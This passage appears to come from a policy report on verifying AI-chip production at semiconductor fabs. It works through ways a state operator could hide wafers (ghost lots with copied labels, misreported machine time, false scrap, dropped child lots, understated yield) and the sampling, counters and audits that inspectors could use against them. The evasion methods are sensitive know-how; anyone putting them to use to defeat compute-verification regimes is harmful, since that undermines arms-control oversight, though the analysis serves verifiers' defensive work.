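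A full count is disruptive, so inspectors will want to sample. Baker describes two kinds of inspection for data centers. Inspectors either pick identifiers from the declared list and ask to see those chips, or go into the room, count what is there and read the identifiers of chips they choose themselves.

The first kind would work against an operator who has removed declared lots, because inspectors would eventually ask for a missing one. It cannot find ghost lots, because the operator can produce every lot on the list. In Baker's formula for sample size, *M* is the number of irregular items. The operator's list contains none, so the formula divides by zero and no sample is large enough. Inspectors could check all 1,200 declared lots and still miss all 26 ghost lots.

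If inspectors choose carriers from the factory floor, they need to open about 105 for a 90 percent chance of finding a ghost lot. They need to open about 200 if the operator has rushed the ghost lots through and only 13 are present. Both figures assume that inspectors recognize a ghost lot when they open its carrier. But the operator could give each ghost lot the identity of a declared one, with the same lot number on the carrier and the same marks on the wafers. An inspector who opened the carrier would then find a matching entry in the MES and move on.

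Inspectors can catch such a twin by its identity alone only if they open both carriers. If they open 105 of 1,226 carriers, the chance that they open both in any given pair is about 0.7 percent. With 26 pairs, the chance of finding at least one complete pair is about 17 percent. Copying labels would therefore reduce the chance of detection from 90 percent to 17 percent.

Inspectors can restore most of it by taking a copy of the MES before they choose any carriers. The copy should record each lot's location and current step. They can then spot a twin because the copy places the declared lot with that number somewhere else. The IAEA uses a similar precaution, the mailbox declaration, in which the operator files regular statements before knowing whether inspectors will come. Baker mentions the practice as a model for chip warehouses. A full count also reveals twins, because it counts carriers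 separately even when they share a label.

Ghost lots also slow the declared lots down, and a verifier might hope to see that from the records alone. Hopf, Ismail and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Efficient Semiconductor Manufacturing*, set out the standard approximation for waiting time in a fab:

*waiting time = variability × U ÷ (1 − U) × processing time*

*U* is the share of capacity in use, and variability is a number that rises with breakdowns, setups and rework. If the declared lots use 90 percent of the example fab's capacity and ghost lots raise this to about 92 percent, *U ÷ (1 − U)* rises from 9 to 11.5. The 2 percent increase in wafers therefore makes every lot wait about 27 percent longer.

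The effect is large but would be hard to use as evidence. The verifier can estimate the fab's variability only from the same records, and in those records a fab with ghost lots looks exactly like an honest fab with more breakdowns. A sudden slowdown would be worth asking about, but none would appear if the operator had run ghost lots from the start. An operator could also avoid the slowdown altogether by cutting declared starts by 2 percent to make room.

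### There is no after hours

A leading fab runs around the clock, so it has no idle night shift for an "after-hours run" of hidden chips. According to ASML's *Customer support*, a stopped machine can cost thousands of euros a minute. Hidden wafers have to take machine time from something else, and the operator has to misreport how that time was used.

Fabs already record machine time in a common format. The current version of E10, a standard published by the trade association SEMI (2022), sorts all of a machine's time into six states that cannot overlap. The definitions below follow FabTime's summary of an earlier version.

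| State | What it covers | How the operator could hide a ghost lot there |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | Processing wafers, including rework | Credit the time to a declared lot |
| Standby | Able to run but not running, for lack of wafers, staff or support equipment | Report the machine as idle |
| Engineering | Experiments, equipment evaluation, software qualification | Report the run as a test |
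| Scheduled downtime | Planned maintenance, setup, changes of consumables | Stretch the maintenance |
| Unscheduled downtime | Repairs, waiting for repairs, checks afterwards | Invent or prolong a fault |
| Nonscheduled | Shifts without staff, factory shutdowns | Run during a reported shutdown |

For each machine over a year, the six must add up:

*productive + standby + engineering + scheduled downtime + unscheduled downtime + nonscheduled = 8,760 hours*

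Only the last state fits the idea of an after-hours run, and a fab that never closes has almost no nonscheduled time to misuse.

Logging a hidden run as standby can look suspicious if wafers were waiting for the machine. FabTime's software divides standby into time when wafers were waiting and time when none were, because an idle machine with wafers waiting means something has gone wrong. Busy fabs nearly always have a queue for lithography, so if the operator reports a lithography machine as idle while the declared records show lots waiting for it, an inspector can ask why.

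Engineering time gives better cover because experiments are irregular and the operator has a good commercial reason to keep them secret. Honest records of engineering time are also inconsistent. Under E10, a machine is in the engineering state only if it could have been processing wafers, but engineers also work on machines that could not. INFICON's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* recommends logging that work as downtime in a separate sub-state. A verifier comparing two fabs could easily mistake a difference in how they log this work for a difference in how they use their machines. But the operator would still have to account for the wafers used in an experiment.

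If the supplier helps with a repair, there are also records of it outside the factory. ASML has around 10,000 people in customer support, working around the clock. If an operator reported a two-day fault on an ASML lithography machine and ASML had no record of a call, the verifier would have reason to investigate. An operator who overstated the length of a real repair by an hour would be much less likely to be caught.

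The operator's safest way to hide ghost lots may be to report their time as productive time spent on declared lots. It could report that every declared lot took 2 percent longer than it did and use the difference for ghost lots, without inventing a fault or an experiment. To detect this, the verifier would need the machine's own record of when each wafer went in and came out.

### Thirteen minutes a day

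The amount of machine time the operator must hide depends on how often each wafer goes through a machine and how fast the machine works. Lithography is the easiest to estimate because the figures are public. The most critical layers of an advanced chip need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. TSMC's 5-nanometer process can use EUV for up to 14 layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*. SemiAnalysis puts the number at about 25 for TSMC's first 3-nanometer process. One widely used EUV machine, the NXE:3600D, processes 160 wafers an hour, and its successor, the NXE:3800E, processes 220, according to ASML's report.

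| EUV time for 2,650 hidden wafers | 14 EUV layers | 25 EUV layers |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through an EUV machine | 37,100 | 66,250 |
| Hours at 160 wafers an hour | about 230 | about 410 |
| Hours at 220 wafers an hour | about 170 | about 300 |

These are minimum times, because ASML measures the speeds at a standard dose of light, some layers need a higher dose, and machines lose time between lots. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most wafers any single machine had processed in a day was just over 3,000, on an NXE:3600D. At that rate, about 125 an hour, the 14-layer case would take about 300 hours.

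The other layers need older types of lithography machine. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, cites cost analyst Scotten Jones's estimate that the 5-nanometer process uses about 70 masks in all, each a plate that carries the pattern for one exposure. If 14 of the 70 are for EUV, the remaining 56 would require about 148,000 more passes. Immersion machines handle the harder of these layers, and Raaijmakers (2021) gives the speed of one such machine as 295 wafers an hour. At that speed, all 148,000 passes would take about 500 hours. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* lists a maximum output of more than 6,000 wafers a day for its latest immersion machines. At 6,000 a day, the same work would take nearly 600 hours.

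If the example fab uses the 14-layer process for all its products and has three EUV machines, each machine would handle about 560,000 declared passes a year. This load is realistic, since Maas and colleagues count 51 EUV machines that each exposed more than 500,000 wafers in 2022. Over a year, the 230 hidden hours would average about 13 minutes per machine per day.

Normal downtime is much larger than the machine time the ghost lots use. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML's newest type of EUV machine was available 84 percent of the time in July 2026, and that ASML was aiming for 90 percent by the end of the year and 93 percent in the long run. At 90 percent availability, the three machines in the example fab would be down for a combined total of about 2,600 hours a year. To hide the ghost lots as downtime, the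 operator would have to report 89.1 percent availability instead.

No verifier could object to 89.1 percent, because ordinary differences between fabs are much larger than the less than one percentage point that the ghost lots need. In 2019, EUV machines were usable about 75 percent of the time on average, but about 85 percent for customers who installed fewer updates, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*. A more complicated process, with 25 EUV layers, would not change this much. The hidden lots would need more hours, but so would the declared lots, and the fab would need more machines, so the hidden share of the work would stay at about 2 percent.

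### Counters that the supplier can read

Annual totals of machine time are therefore too coarse, but the machines also record what they do moment by moment, and some of this information leaves the fab. *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (Gerhardt, 2025), by an ASML engineer, describes a remote connection, in use since 2005, that supports all of ASML's machines. ASML monitors how lithography machines in customers' fabs perform around the clock and downloads data from them, but it can take control only if the operator approves.

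ASML clearly uses wafer counts from its EUV machines. Maas and colleagues give a running total of 124 million wafers exposed on these machines by early 2023, and the highest daily and weekly output of any single machine. Van Gerven reports a total of 1.35 million exposures on the newest type by July 2026. ASML, which has no part in the deception, may therefore already have a count of a declared fab's EUV production on its computers in another country.

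Whether the count can reveal a 2 percent excess depends on how the verifier uses it. In the example fab, declared wafers account for 1.68 million EUV passes a year, and ghost lots add 37,100. The counter records every pass, but the verifier doesn't know exactly how many to expect, because engineers strip off and repeat some bad exposures and also run test wafers. If repeats and tests actually add 5 percent, which is again an assumption, the operator could hide the ghost lots by claiming that they add about 7 percent.

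The excess is easier to see when use is counted separately for each mask. Ghost lots with AI dies need the same patterns as declared AI lots, so the whole surplus falls on the AI masks, where it amounts to 4.4 percent of declared use. A better check is to match each run in the machine's log to a declared lot. Even one run of 25 wafers that used an AI mask but matches no declared lot would need an explanation, whatever the annual total.

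Other counters can help check the records of machine time. SEMI has extended E10 to measures of work done, such as the number of pulses a lithography laser has fired or the hours a radio-frequency generator has run. Neither would give the number of wafers to within 2 percent, because the dose and the recipe vary. But if a laser's pulse count rose for an hour while the machine was recorded as waiting for a part, that record is wrong. The operator could reply that engineers were checking a repair, which also counts as downtime, but this explanation becomes less believable each time it is used.

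Supplier data has serious limits as evidence. ASML collects it for maintenance, under contracts that protect its customers' secrets, and would need legal authority to give it to an inspectorate. The data comes from machines in the operator's building and crosses the operator's network, so a state might alter it or cut the connection, though a cut would at least be visible. If a fab's lithography machines came from a domestic maker, inspectors would have no foreign supplier to ask. In those cases, the verifier would need Baker's other option, which is to put its own instruments on the machines. A simple sensor that recorded when each wafer entered a lithography machine would be enough to test the log, if inspectors could seal it against tampering.

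### Chemicals and electricity

A ghost wafer needs as much resist, gas and cleaning fluid as a declared one, so hidden production would raise purchases of these materials by at most 2.2 percent. To detect that increase, the verifier would have to know the normal consumption per wafer to within about 1 percent, and it changes for ordinary reasons. If a tenth of the fab's starts moved from a product with 60 masks to one with 70, the number of resist coatings would rise by about 1.5 percent with no extra wafers. Engineers also adjust recipes, flush pipes and throw away expired stock. Deliveries arrive in bulk and may sit in tanks for weeks. A verifier might detect hidden production of 20 percent of the output from purchase records, but is unlikely to detect 2 percent.

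Electricity is a weaker check still, because most of it does not depend on production. Hopf and colleagues, who include engineers at the chipmaker Infineon, divide a fab's consumption into a fixed part, mainly for keeping the cleanroom at the right temperature, humidity and cleanliness, and a variable part that rises with output:

*electricity used = maximum use × (F + (1 − F) × U)*

*F* is the fixed share of electricity use at full production, and *U* is again the share of capacity in use. Hopf and colleagues find that the fixed part is usually larger than the variable part, but that many companies do not know the split because they meter only whole buildings. If *F* is 70 percent and ghost lots raise *U* from 90 to 92 percent, electricity use rises by 0.6 percent. The increase would be about 1 percent with *F* at 50 percent, and only 0.2 percent with *F* at 90 percent.

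According to SEMI, the processing machines and their pumps use up to 44 percent of a typical fab's electricity. Even if all of that rose in step with the number of wafers, 2.2 percent more wafers would add about 1 percent to the total, which is similar to the earlier ceiling. McKinsey also observes that fabs' energy costs stay relatively stable when they make fewer chips.

An increase of this size would be lost among other changes. The consulting firm WWK (2019) says that weekly output, chip complexity and even the weather significantly affect a fab's electricity use, and that this is one reason fabs struggle to measure the effect of their own energy savings. If a company with full access to its meters has trouble isolating a deliberate change, an outsider has little chance of finding a hidden 0.6 percent increase.

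A meter on a single machine is more useful, for the same reason the pulse counter is. Etching and deposition machines draw extra power to create and sustain plasma, an electrically charged gas. A verifier could therefore see when the machine was processing something and compare those times with the machine's declared state. Hopf and colleagues note that sensors on individual machines are rare, so the verifier would probably have to install them.

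Consumption totals also have a flaw that better meters would not fix, because the verifier has to learn what a normal wafer uses from a fab that is already running. If the operator has been processing ghost lots since before the agreement began, the average already includes the gas, resist and electricity those lots use. Later months would then look normal, and the verifier would notice a change only if the operator stopped processing ghost lots.

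## Inflated scrap and split lots: recorded wafers that drop out of the account

A ghost lot requires secret blank wafers and unrecorded carriers. An operator can avoid needing either by recording a wafer when it enters production and dropping it from the account later. The operator can report the wafer as scrap and finish it anyway, or split it off from its lot and let the new, smaller lot disappear from the records.

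### Why fabs scrap wafers

Fabs scrap wafers because of damage, a wrong recipe, or skipped or repeated steps, according to Leachman's *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (2014). Inspections along the line catch some of these errors. An electrical test of special structures on the wafer catches others, and is almost always done just before the wafer leaves the fab.

Edwards' *Foundry avoids a batch wafer loss by eliminating risk in SubFab* warns that one pump failure can ruin a whole batch of up to 125 wafers. The operator of the example fab needs to record about 220 AI wafers a month as lost, so two invented pump failures would be enough. But each would require a broken pump, a repair record and a machine out of action, and the pump maker would know whether it had sold a replacement. Small losses need less explanation, and 220 wafers a month is only about seven a day.

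Chipmakers rarely publish how many wafers they scrap. Menon (1994), in *A Constraint-based Systems Approach to Line Yield Improvement in Semiconductor Wafer Fabrication*, surveyed Intel's fabs with a questionnaire, but the thesis omits Intel's answers, which are proprietary. The questions still show where honest practice can vary. Menon asked whether operators, technicians or engineers may scrap a wafer, how many wafers a fab must lose before anyone investigates, and whether staff feel comfortable entering the true cause. If some do not, even an honest fab's scrap records will contain wrong causes. Someone who knew the threshold for an investigation could keep the number of wafers in each false scrap report below it.

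### Three times the normal scrap

If 2 percent of the example fab's AI wafers really become scrap, it loses 100 of the 5,000 it starts each month. Adding 220 false losses would raise the scrap rate from 2 to 6.4 percent. INFICON's *FabTime Newsletter* (2026) suggests that fab managers watch the number of wafers scrapped per 1,000 moves, where a move is one wafer completing one step. At 1,400 steps per wafer, the example fab's figure would rise from about 0.014 to 0.046. Managers who saw that increase would look for the cause, so the operator would have to keep the false losses out of the records its own engineers use.

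Bad luck could not explain a rise of this size. If every accident ruins 25 wafers, the fab would expect 48 accidents and 1,200 lost AI wafers a year, with a standard deviation (the typical random variation from year to year) of about 170 wafers. An excess of 2,650 wafers is more than fifteen times that. But an operator who wanted only 10,000 hidden chips a year would need 265 extra wafers, or one and a half standard deviations, and ordinary accidents can easily cause that many extra losses in a year.

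An operator who was cheating before the agreement began will have reported 6.4 percent all along, so the verifier needs a comparison other than the operator's past reports. It could compare the scrap rate with that of other products in the same fab, because a robot that drops a wafer ruins it whatever the pattern on it. If AI wafers and phone-processor wafers go through the same machines, and the operator reports three times as much scrap on the AI wafers, the operator should be able to explain why. There may be an honest reason, such as a newer design with more steps.

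The verifier also has to specify how the operator calculates the scrap rate. In 2008, FabTime described several methods that its customers had suggested. One compares the wafers a fab ships in a week with all the wafers it scraps that week. Another counts only the scrap from lots that shipped, and FabTime could not say how this method should treat a lot that was scrapped entirely. An operator that falsely reported nine whole lots a month as ruined would show 6.4 percent scrap if it counted all losses, but only about 2 percent if it counted just the scrap from lots that shipped.

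### Disasters as cover

A single accident can destroy more wafers than the operator needs to hide in a year. In early 2019, abnormal yields at TSMC's Fab 14B led the company to discover that a chemical supplier had delivered a bad batch of photoresist (TSMC, 2019). A foreign polymer in the resist had damaged wafers on the 12- and 16-nanometer processes. TSMC expected the incident to reduce that quarter's revenue by about $550 million. AnandTech's *TSMC's Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* cites media reports that 10,000 to 30,000 wafers were affected, though TSMC confirmed neither figure. Even the lower figure is nearly four times the 2,650 wafers that the example fab's operator wants.

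The press figures of 10,000 and 30,000 wafers may both be too low. Dividing $550 million by these counts gives about $55,000 and $18,000 per wafer, but a wafer of that generation sold for several thousand dollars. A verifier could do the same calculation for any listed company, though it would give only a rough count.

The photoresist incident was one of several large losses at TSMC within seven years. The company's accounts record the money lost but not the number of wafers:

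| Event | Loss in TSMC's accounts | Press estimates of wafers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Computer virus, August 2018 | NT$2.6 billion | None cited here |
| Bad photoresist, January 2019 | NT$3.4 billion | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| Earthquake, April 2024 | NT$3 billion after insurance | None cited here |
| Earthquakes, January 2025 | NT$5.3 billion after insurance | 20,000 to more than 55,000 |

The virus and photoresist losses come from TSMC's annual report for 2019, and the earthquake losses, which include damage to buildings and machines, from its report for 2024. After the January 2025 earthquake, TSMC said only that "a certain number" of wafers in process had to be scrapped (*January 2025 Revenue Report and the Statement on the Impact of Earthquake*, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* cited an estimate of up to 20,000. TrendForce cited reports of 25,000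 to 30,000 damaged wafers at one fab and more than 30,000 at another. Outside estimates vary so widely that nobody outside the company would notice another 2,650 wafers recorded as scrap.

Deciding which wafers to scrap after an accident also takes judgment. In 2019, TSMC at first expected to salvage something from about 10,000 wafers affected by an accident, according to bit-tech's *TSMC warns of £426m hit from Fab 14B yield issue*. It then decided to scrap more of them than planned to protect the quality of customers' chips. Some of those wafers may well have carried working dies. A state short of AI chips might accept dies that a commercial customer would refuse, so the operator might not have to lie about the damage. It could scrap the wafers for legitimate reasons and then not destroy them.

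An operator cannot cause an earthquake, and seismometer records from anywhere in the world would show if it had invented one. It could more easily claim that a chemical was contaminated, but the supplier would have its own record of the batch. Inspectors could also ask customers, since TSMC had to agree replacement deliveries with each customer affected in 2019. These outsiders could confirm that an accident happened and roughly how serious it was, but not whether it ruined 10,000 wafers or only 7,350. If a state-owned fab supplied only state customers, inspectors would have no independent customers to ask.

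TSMC made up its lost production in the following quarter. If the agreement caps the number of finished chips, an operator that reports a false loss would expect permission to do the same, and would then have both the hidden wafers and their replacements.

### Processing after the scrap date

When an operator records a wafer as scrap, the MES closes that wafer's record. Any machine that later processes the wafer creates evidence that the record is false. The simplest way to keep processing the wafer is to leave it in its slot with its old lot. The carrier then holds 25 wafers when the MES lists 24, and a machine that scans the slots will find the extra one.

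The operator can reduce this evidence by reporting the loss later. If it reports each wafer as ruined halfway through production, the wafer spends another six weeks on the floor. About 330 supposedly scrapped wafers would then be in process at any time, enough to fill 13 carriers. If it instead reports a failure at the final electrical test, the wafer needs no further processing in the fab, so neither the machine logs nor a count of the floor would show anything wrong.

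However, too many failures at the final test would look odd. Menon argues that losing a wafer late in production hurts a fab more than losing it early, because the wafer has used more time on the machines that limit the fab's output. Fabs therefore have a strong reason to catch errors early. If most of the AI scrap came from the last step, inspectors could ask to repeat the electrical test on some of the failed wafers, provided those wafers were still available.

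### Asking for the wafer

A verifier could require the operator to put every scrapped AI wafer, whole or broken, into a sealed store on the site, and to destroy none until inspectors had examined a sample. The store need not be large, since even 10,000 wafers scrapped after a disaster would fit in 400 carriers.

Unlike ghost lots, wafers falsely reported as scrap are on the operator's list, so inspectors can pick entries from it and ask to see the wafers. In a year with no disaster, the example fab would report 3,850 scrapped AI wafers, and 2,650 of those reports would be false. The table assumes the operator has put nothing in the store to replace the wafers it kept.

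| Case | False entries | All AI scrap reported | Wafers to request for a 90 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hidden chips, ordinary year | 2,650 | 3,850 | 2 |
| 10,000 hidden chips, ordinary year | 265 | 1,465 | 12 |
| 100,000 hidden chips, reported as part of a disaster | 2,650 | 10,000 | 8 |

These samples are far smaller than the 105 carriers that inspectors would have to open to find a ghost lot. A disaster can convincingly explain missing wafers in the accounts, but inspectors who ask to see eight of the wafers recorded as scrapped would probably discover the deception.

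The operator will sometimes have an honest reason for being unable to show inspectors a wafer. Leachman notes that engineers send some low-yielding wafers for physical analysis, which can destroy them. Wafers also shatter inside machines. A whole 300-millimeter wafer weighs about 128 grams, so inspectors could weigh the fragments, but a dishonest operator could claim that some had gone down a drain. The agreement could count a wafer as good whenever the operator cannot show it to inspectors. An honest fab would then lose part of its allowance whenever a wafer broke badly, and would presumably ask for a small exemption.

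Watching the destruction is a weaker check, because the operator may have kept the good wafers and substituted worthless ones. Inspectors who see 3,850 wafers go into a crusher can confirm how many were destroyed, but not that they were the wafers on the list.

The identifier engraved on each wafer is not enough to prevent this, because an operator with grinding and engraving equipment could copy a good wafer's number onto a bad one. Companies that recondition used test wafers may grind off the mark along with the surface, and Semiconductor Digest's *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (2008), written for an industry research group, asks them to engrave the same identifier again in the same position.

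Inspectors therefore have to examine the wafer itself. A microscope would show at once that a used test wafer has no AI pattern. An operator could print the pattern of one layer on top, but inspectors could cut through a sample and see that the layers below were missing. They could also measure thickness. *Downgrade decision for control/dummy wafers in a fab* (Wu, Chien and Lu, 2004), which studied older fabs with 200-millimeter wafers, reports that reconditioning grinds off 20 to 30 microns each time. A new 300-millimeter wafer is about 775 microns thick, so one reconditioned twice would be noticeably thinner.

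If inspectors do cut samples, a convincing substitute must have gone through as many steps as the wafer it replaces. Suppose a wafer takes 1,400 steps and the operator reports one ruined at step 300. The operator must then hide 300 steps on the substitute and the remaining 1,100 on the real wafer. If the operator waits until step 1,390, the real wafer needs only ten more steps, but the substitute needs 1,390. In both cases, the operator has to hide 1,400 steps and find one extra blank, the same as for a ghost wafer. With a sealed store and proper examination, inflating scrap is therefore no easier than running ghost lots.

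An operator could still find cheaper substitutes, such as genuine scrap from a sister fab that makes the same AI die and has no sealed store, or ruined AI wafers saved from before the agreement. The verifier would need a sealed store at every fab making the design, and would have to count old scrap on the first day.

### One lot, two splits and a merge

Scrapping a wafer at least creates an entry that inspectors can question. Splitting a lot can remove wafers from the account without one.

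Fabs also split lots for honest reasons other than experiments. Engineers may send one or two wafers through a risky step and measure them before committing the others. When some wafers fail an inspection, the fab usually puts them in a separate "rework child" lot and repeats the faulty steps, as FabTime (2021) explains. The other wafers, called the parent lot, either wait for the child or go on without it. If they go on, the child may continue alone or join another lot. A fab may also split off a few wafers that a customer needs urgently. INFICON recommends keeping urgent lots to 5 percent of wafers in process, or about 60 carriers' worth in the example fab.

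At each split, the MES creates a new lot, links it to its parent and lists the wafers that moved. When lots merge, it records that too. The resulting family tree is called the lot's genealogy. Take an invented lot, A, that starts with 25 AI wafers:

| Event | Lot A | Child A1 | Child A2 | Wafers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot A starts | 25 | | | 25 |
| Five wafers fail inspection and go for rework | 20 | 5 | | 25 |
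| Four wafers go to an etching experiment | 16 | 5 | 4 | 25 |
| The reworked wafers rejoin lot A | 21 | | 4 | 25 |
| Lot A finishes | 21 | | No further entry | 21 |

An inspector who reads only lot A's history will find no mistake. The lot started with 25 wafers, split off five and four into child lots, got the five back and finished with 21. The gap shows up only when the inspector adds up lot A and all its child lots. Of the 25 wafers started, the records show 21 finished and none scrapped or still in process. The other four are in child A2, which the operator has secretly finished.

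Wafers are harder to account for when lots from different families merge. If the five reworked wafers had joined another lot, B, then lot A would have finished with 16 wafers, and the inspector would have needed B's history to account for the difference. B might have children in other lots as well. Lot-by-lot accounts are awkward even without cheating. FabTime's 2008 newsletter asked readers how to count the scrap from a parent lot with several children without counting it twice. If a verifier finds that a family does not add up, the cause might be only a counting error of this kind.

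The verifier can avoid most of the confusion by following wafers instead of lots. Every wafer should be in exactly one lot until the fab finishes or scraps it. A search of the MES for wafers with no final entry and no current location would return the four from child A2, however often the lots had split and merged. To hide them from this search, the operator would have to show the verifier a false copy of the MES in which lot A started with only 21 wafers. The recorded starts would then omit the four wafers, so four blanks would be unaccounted for, as with any other ghost wafers.

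To supply 100,000 chips, the operator would also have to drop many child lots from the record, about 660 a year at four wafers each. The example fab starts only 2,400 AI lots a year, so more than a quarter of them would have to lose a child lot. The operator would probably combine the dropped wafers into full carriers, which would put nine unrecorded lots a month on the floor, where inspectors could find them. For 10,000 chips, 66 dropped child lots would be enough, affecting fewer than 3 percent of AI lots.

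### Wafers that become engineering material

Instead of letting child A2 vanish, the operator could change its recorded owner from production to engineering. FabTime's software groups lots by owner, with categories such as production, engineering and test. The change would take four wafers out of the product account, and it would be plausible because engineers do use up wafers, by running them under the wrong conditions on purpose or cutting them open.

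Wafers may move in the other direction too. In a questionnaire, Menon asked fabs whether they downgraded scrapped production wafers to engineering wafers, and whether they had a procedure for upgrading wafers back into production. Menon also asked which kinds of wafer they included in their loss figures, such as engineering wafers or "short-loop" wafers, which go through only part of the process. Two honest fabs with the same losses could report different rates, so a verifier could not treat the difference as evidence of cheating.

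The agreement could prevent reclassification by defining an AI wafer according to its pattern. Any wafer with the pattern of an AI die would stay in the AI account, whoever owned it, until the fab shipped it or put it in the scrap store. The four wafers in child A2 would still count as AI wafers, and the operator would have to present them after the experiment. Operators would dislike this rule because engineering lots often carry designs that their customers have not announced. They would probably ask to exempt some of these lots, and they could hide wafers in any exempt lot.

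### Test wafers and a count of all the silicon

Non-product wafers far outnumber the wafers the operator wants to hide. Wu and colleagues describe a typical 200-millimeter fab that processed 30,000 product wafers and released 21,000 control and dummy wafers a month. Control wafers are used for measurements, and dummy wafers help keep the temperature even in furnaces. Together they made up 41 percent of all wafers entering the line. *Pull system for control and dummy wafers* (Chen and Lee, 2003) cites earlier work in which fabs started 0.1 to 3 test wafers for each product wafer, so the share could range from 9 to 75 percent. These figures are more than twenty years old, and a modern fab may differ.

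At the ratio Wu and colleagues found, the example fab would release 84,000 non-product wafers a year alongside its 120,000 product wafers. If an operator running ghost lots reported its 2,650 blanks as test wafers, the non-product total would rise by about 3 percent. Fabs vary too widely for a verifier to call that excessive.

Following the wafers to the end of their lives would be a better check. According to Wu and colleagues, a new test wafer goes through reconditioning about twice on average, so only a third of the 84,000 would be new blanks. In their model, the fab eventually scraps every one of these, and over a long period the two numbers must match:

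*new test wafers = worn-out test wafers + growth in the stock of test wafers*

The example fab uses 28,000 new test wafers a year, but its operator would have reported 30,650. The operator could show only 28,000 worn-out wafers, and might explain the difference by claiming that its stock of test wafers had grown. Inspectors would have to count the stock to check this claim. The stock would contain about 17,000 wafers if it were in proportion to the one that Wu and colleagues describe.

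Some worn-out wafers will be off site, because outside companies often recondition them. SEMI's *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Forecast* counted 20 such companies at the time. Their records of what they received and returned would help the verifier, as long as the state did not control the companies.

The same count would hinder an operator who wanted to fill the scrap store with old test wafers. Each one it used as a substitute would be missing from the pile of worn-out test wafers. The verifier can therefore combine product, engineering and test wafers in a single account:

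*stock at the start + blanks delivered = wafers shipped + wafers destroyed + stock at the end*

Here, stock means every wafer on the site or away for reconditioning, whatever its condition. An operator can move a wafer between categories without changing the total, but secretly removing one leaves the total one wafer short, and only an undeclared blank from outside could make up the difference.

A gap of 2,650 wafers would be 1.8 percent of the 148,000 blanks the example fab openly uses each year. The account can reveal a gap that small only if the fab keeps good track of its test wafers. Semiconductor Digest reported in 2008 that modern fabs tracked product wafers closely but handled non-product wafers by hand, with minimal tracking. If the example fab honestly lost track of one in ten of its new test wafers, the gap would be 2,800 a year, slightly more than the operator wants to hide. In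 2008 the industry group advised fabs to save money by engraving an identifier on every test wafer and tracking it in the same software as the product. A verifier would need to make this a requirement.

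## Falsified yield: good dies reported as failures

An operator can let inspectors follow every wafer from delivery to the final test and still hide chips, by recording some working dies as failures and keeping them. The operator buys the blank wafers openly, declares the wafer starts and can show inspectors each finished wafer. Only the test results for the hidden dies are false.

### Five dies on every three wafers

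At wafer test, the tester assigns each die to a numbered group called a bin. One bin may hold dies that meet every target, another dies that work only at a lower speed, and others dies with a particular fault. SemiAnalysis' *Samsung Electronics Cultural Issues Are Causing Disasters In Samsung Foundry* distinguishes catastrophic losses, where a transistor or wire doesn't function at all, from parametric losses, where everything functions but the die misses its target for speed, power or voltage. The wafer map records the bin for each die position. After sawing, a machine picks out the dies that the map lists as good and leaves the rest as rejects.

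The example fab tests 60,000 AI wafers a year with 63 candidate dies on each, or 3.78 million dies. The operator wants 100,000 of these, or 2.65 percent, so it has to report a yield 2.65 percentage points below the true one. For this path, the fab's assumed 60 percent yield is the declared figure, so the true yield is 62.65 percent.

Spread evenly, that is five false failures on every three wafers. An average map would show 25 failures instead of 23 or 24, and nobody could pick out the false ones by eye. The operator could also place them next to real failures, where fabs already reject dies that may be good. Semiconductor Engineering's *How Guardbanding Of Inline Wafer Defects Can Improve Chip Reliability Insurance* describes software that searches wafer maps for known bad dies and also rejects their neighbors, because a die that passes its tests may still be weak enough to fail later in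 a customer's product. IEEE's *Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap* (2023) lists this method, "good die, bad neighborhood", among the common ones. If we assume the example fab rejects 3 percent of its AI dies for this reason, it would have about 113,000 rejects a year that probably work, without making any false entries.

### What the yield ought to be

A verifier might try to calculate the yield from the size of the die. The simplest formula, the Poisson model, assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random and that a single defect kills a die:

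*yield = e^(−D × A)*

*D* is the average number of defects per square centimeter, and *A* is the die's area in square centimeters. The example fab's AI die covers 8 square centimeters. With 0.0625 defects per square centimeter, the average die has half a defect, and the formula gives a yield of 60.7 percent.

Large dies need processes with very few defects. Cutress (2020) wrote in *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* that anything below 0.5 defects per square centimeter is usually good. At 0.5, a phone processor of 1 square centimeter would yield 60.7 percent, but the AI die would yield less than 2 percent.

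Real defects tend to cluster, for instance around particles from a machine or near the wafer's edge. Some dies then collect several defects while others escape, so the Poisson model is too pessimistic, as IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* explains. The usual alternative is the negative binomial model:

*yield = (1 + D × A ÷ α)^(−α)*

A smaller *α* means stronger clustering. For dies that average half a defect each, GlobalSino's *Electron microscopy* gives a yield of 64.0 percent when *α* is 2 and 66.7 percent when it is 1. The choice of *α* alone therefore changes the calculated yield by more than the 2.65 points the operator wants to hide.

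Comparing two products from the same process has the same problem. Suppose the operator reports that a phone processor of 1 square centimeter yields 94 percent. The Poisson model then predicts 61.0 percent for the AI die, and the negative binomial model with an *α* of 2 predicts 63.9 percent. A declared yield of 60 percent looks a little low, but an engineer could easily explain the difference. The operator also reports the phone processor's yield and could understate it by half a point to match. The formulas would still expose an operator who declared 40 percent for the AI die alongside 94 percent for the phone processor.

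### Measuring it independently

The verifier can get its own figure by choosing AI dies at random from finished wafers, before the operator has sorted them, and testing them on equipment it trusts. The standard error, which is the typical error due to the luck of the draw, is

*standard error = √(yield × (1 − yield) ÷ number of dies tested)*

At a yield of 60 percent, 3,750 dies give a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. If the inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest fab, they set the alarm limit 1.645 standard errors above the declared yield, at about 61.3 percent. A true yield of 62.65 percent is about 1.7 standard errors above that limit, so they would detect the full diversion about 95 percent of the time.

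It would be convenient to test 60 whole wafers, which hold about 3,750 dies. But dies on the same wafer share its history, and a second die from a bad wafer tells the inspectors less than a die from a new one. The number they need grows by this factor:

*1 + (dies taken per wafer − 1) × ρ*

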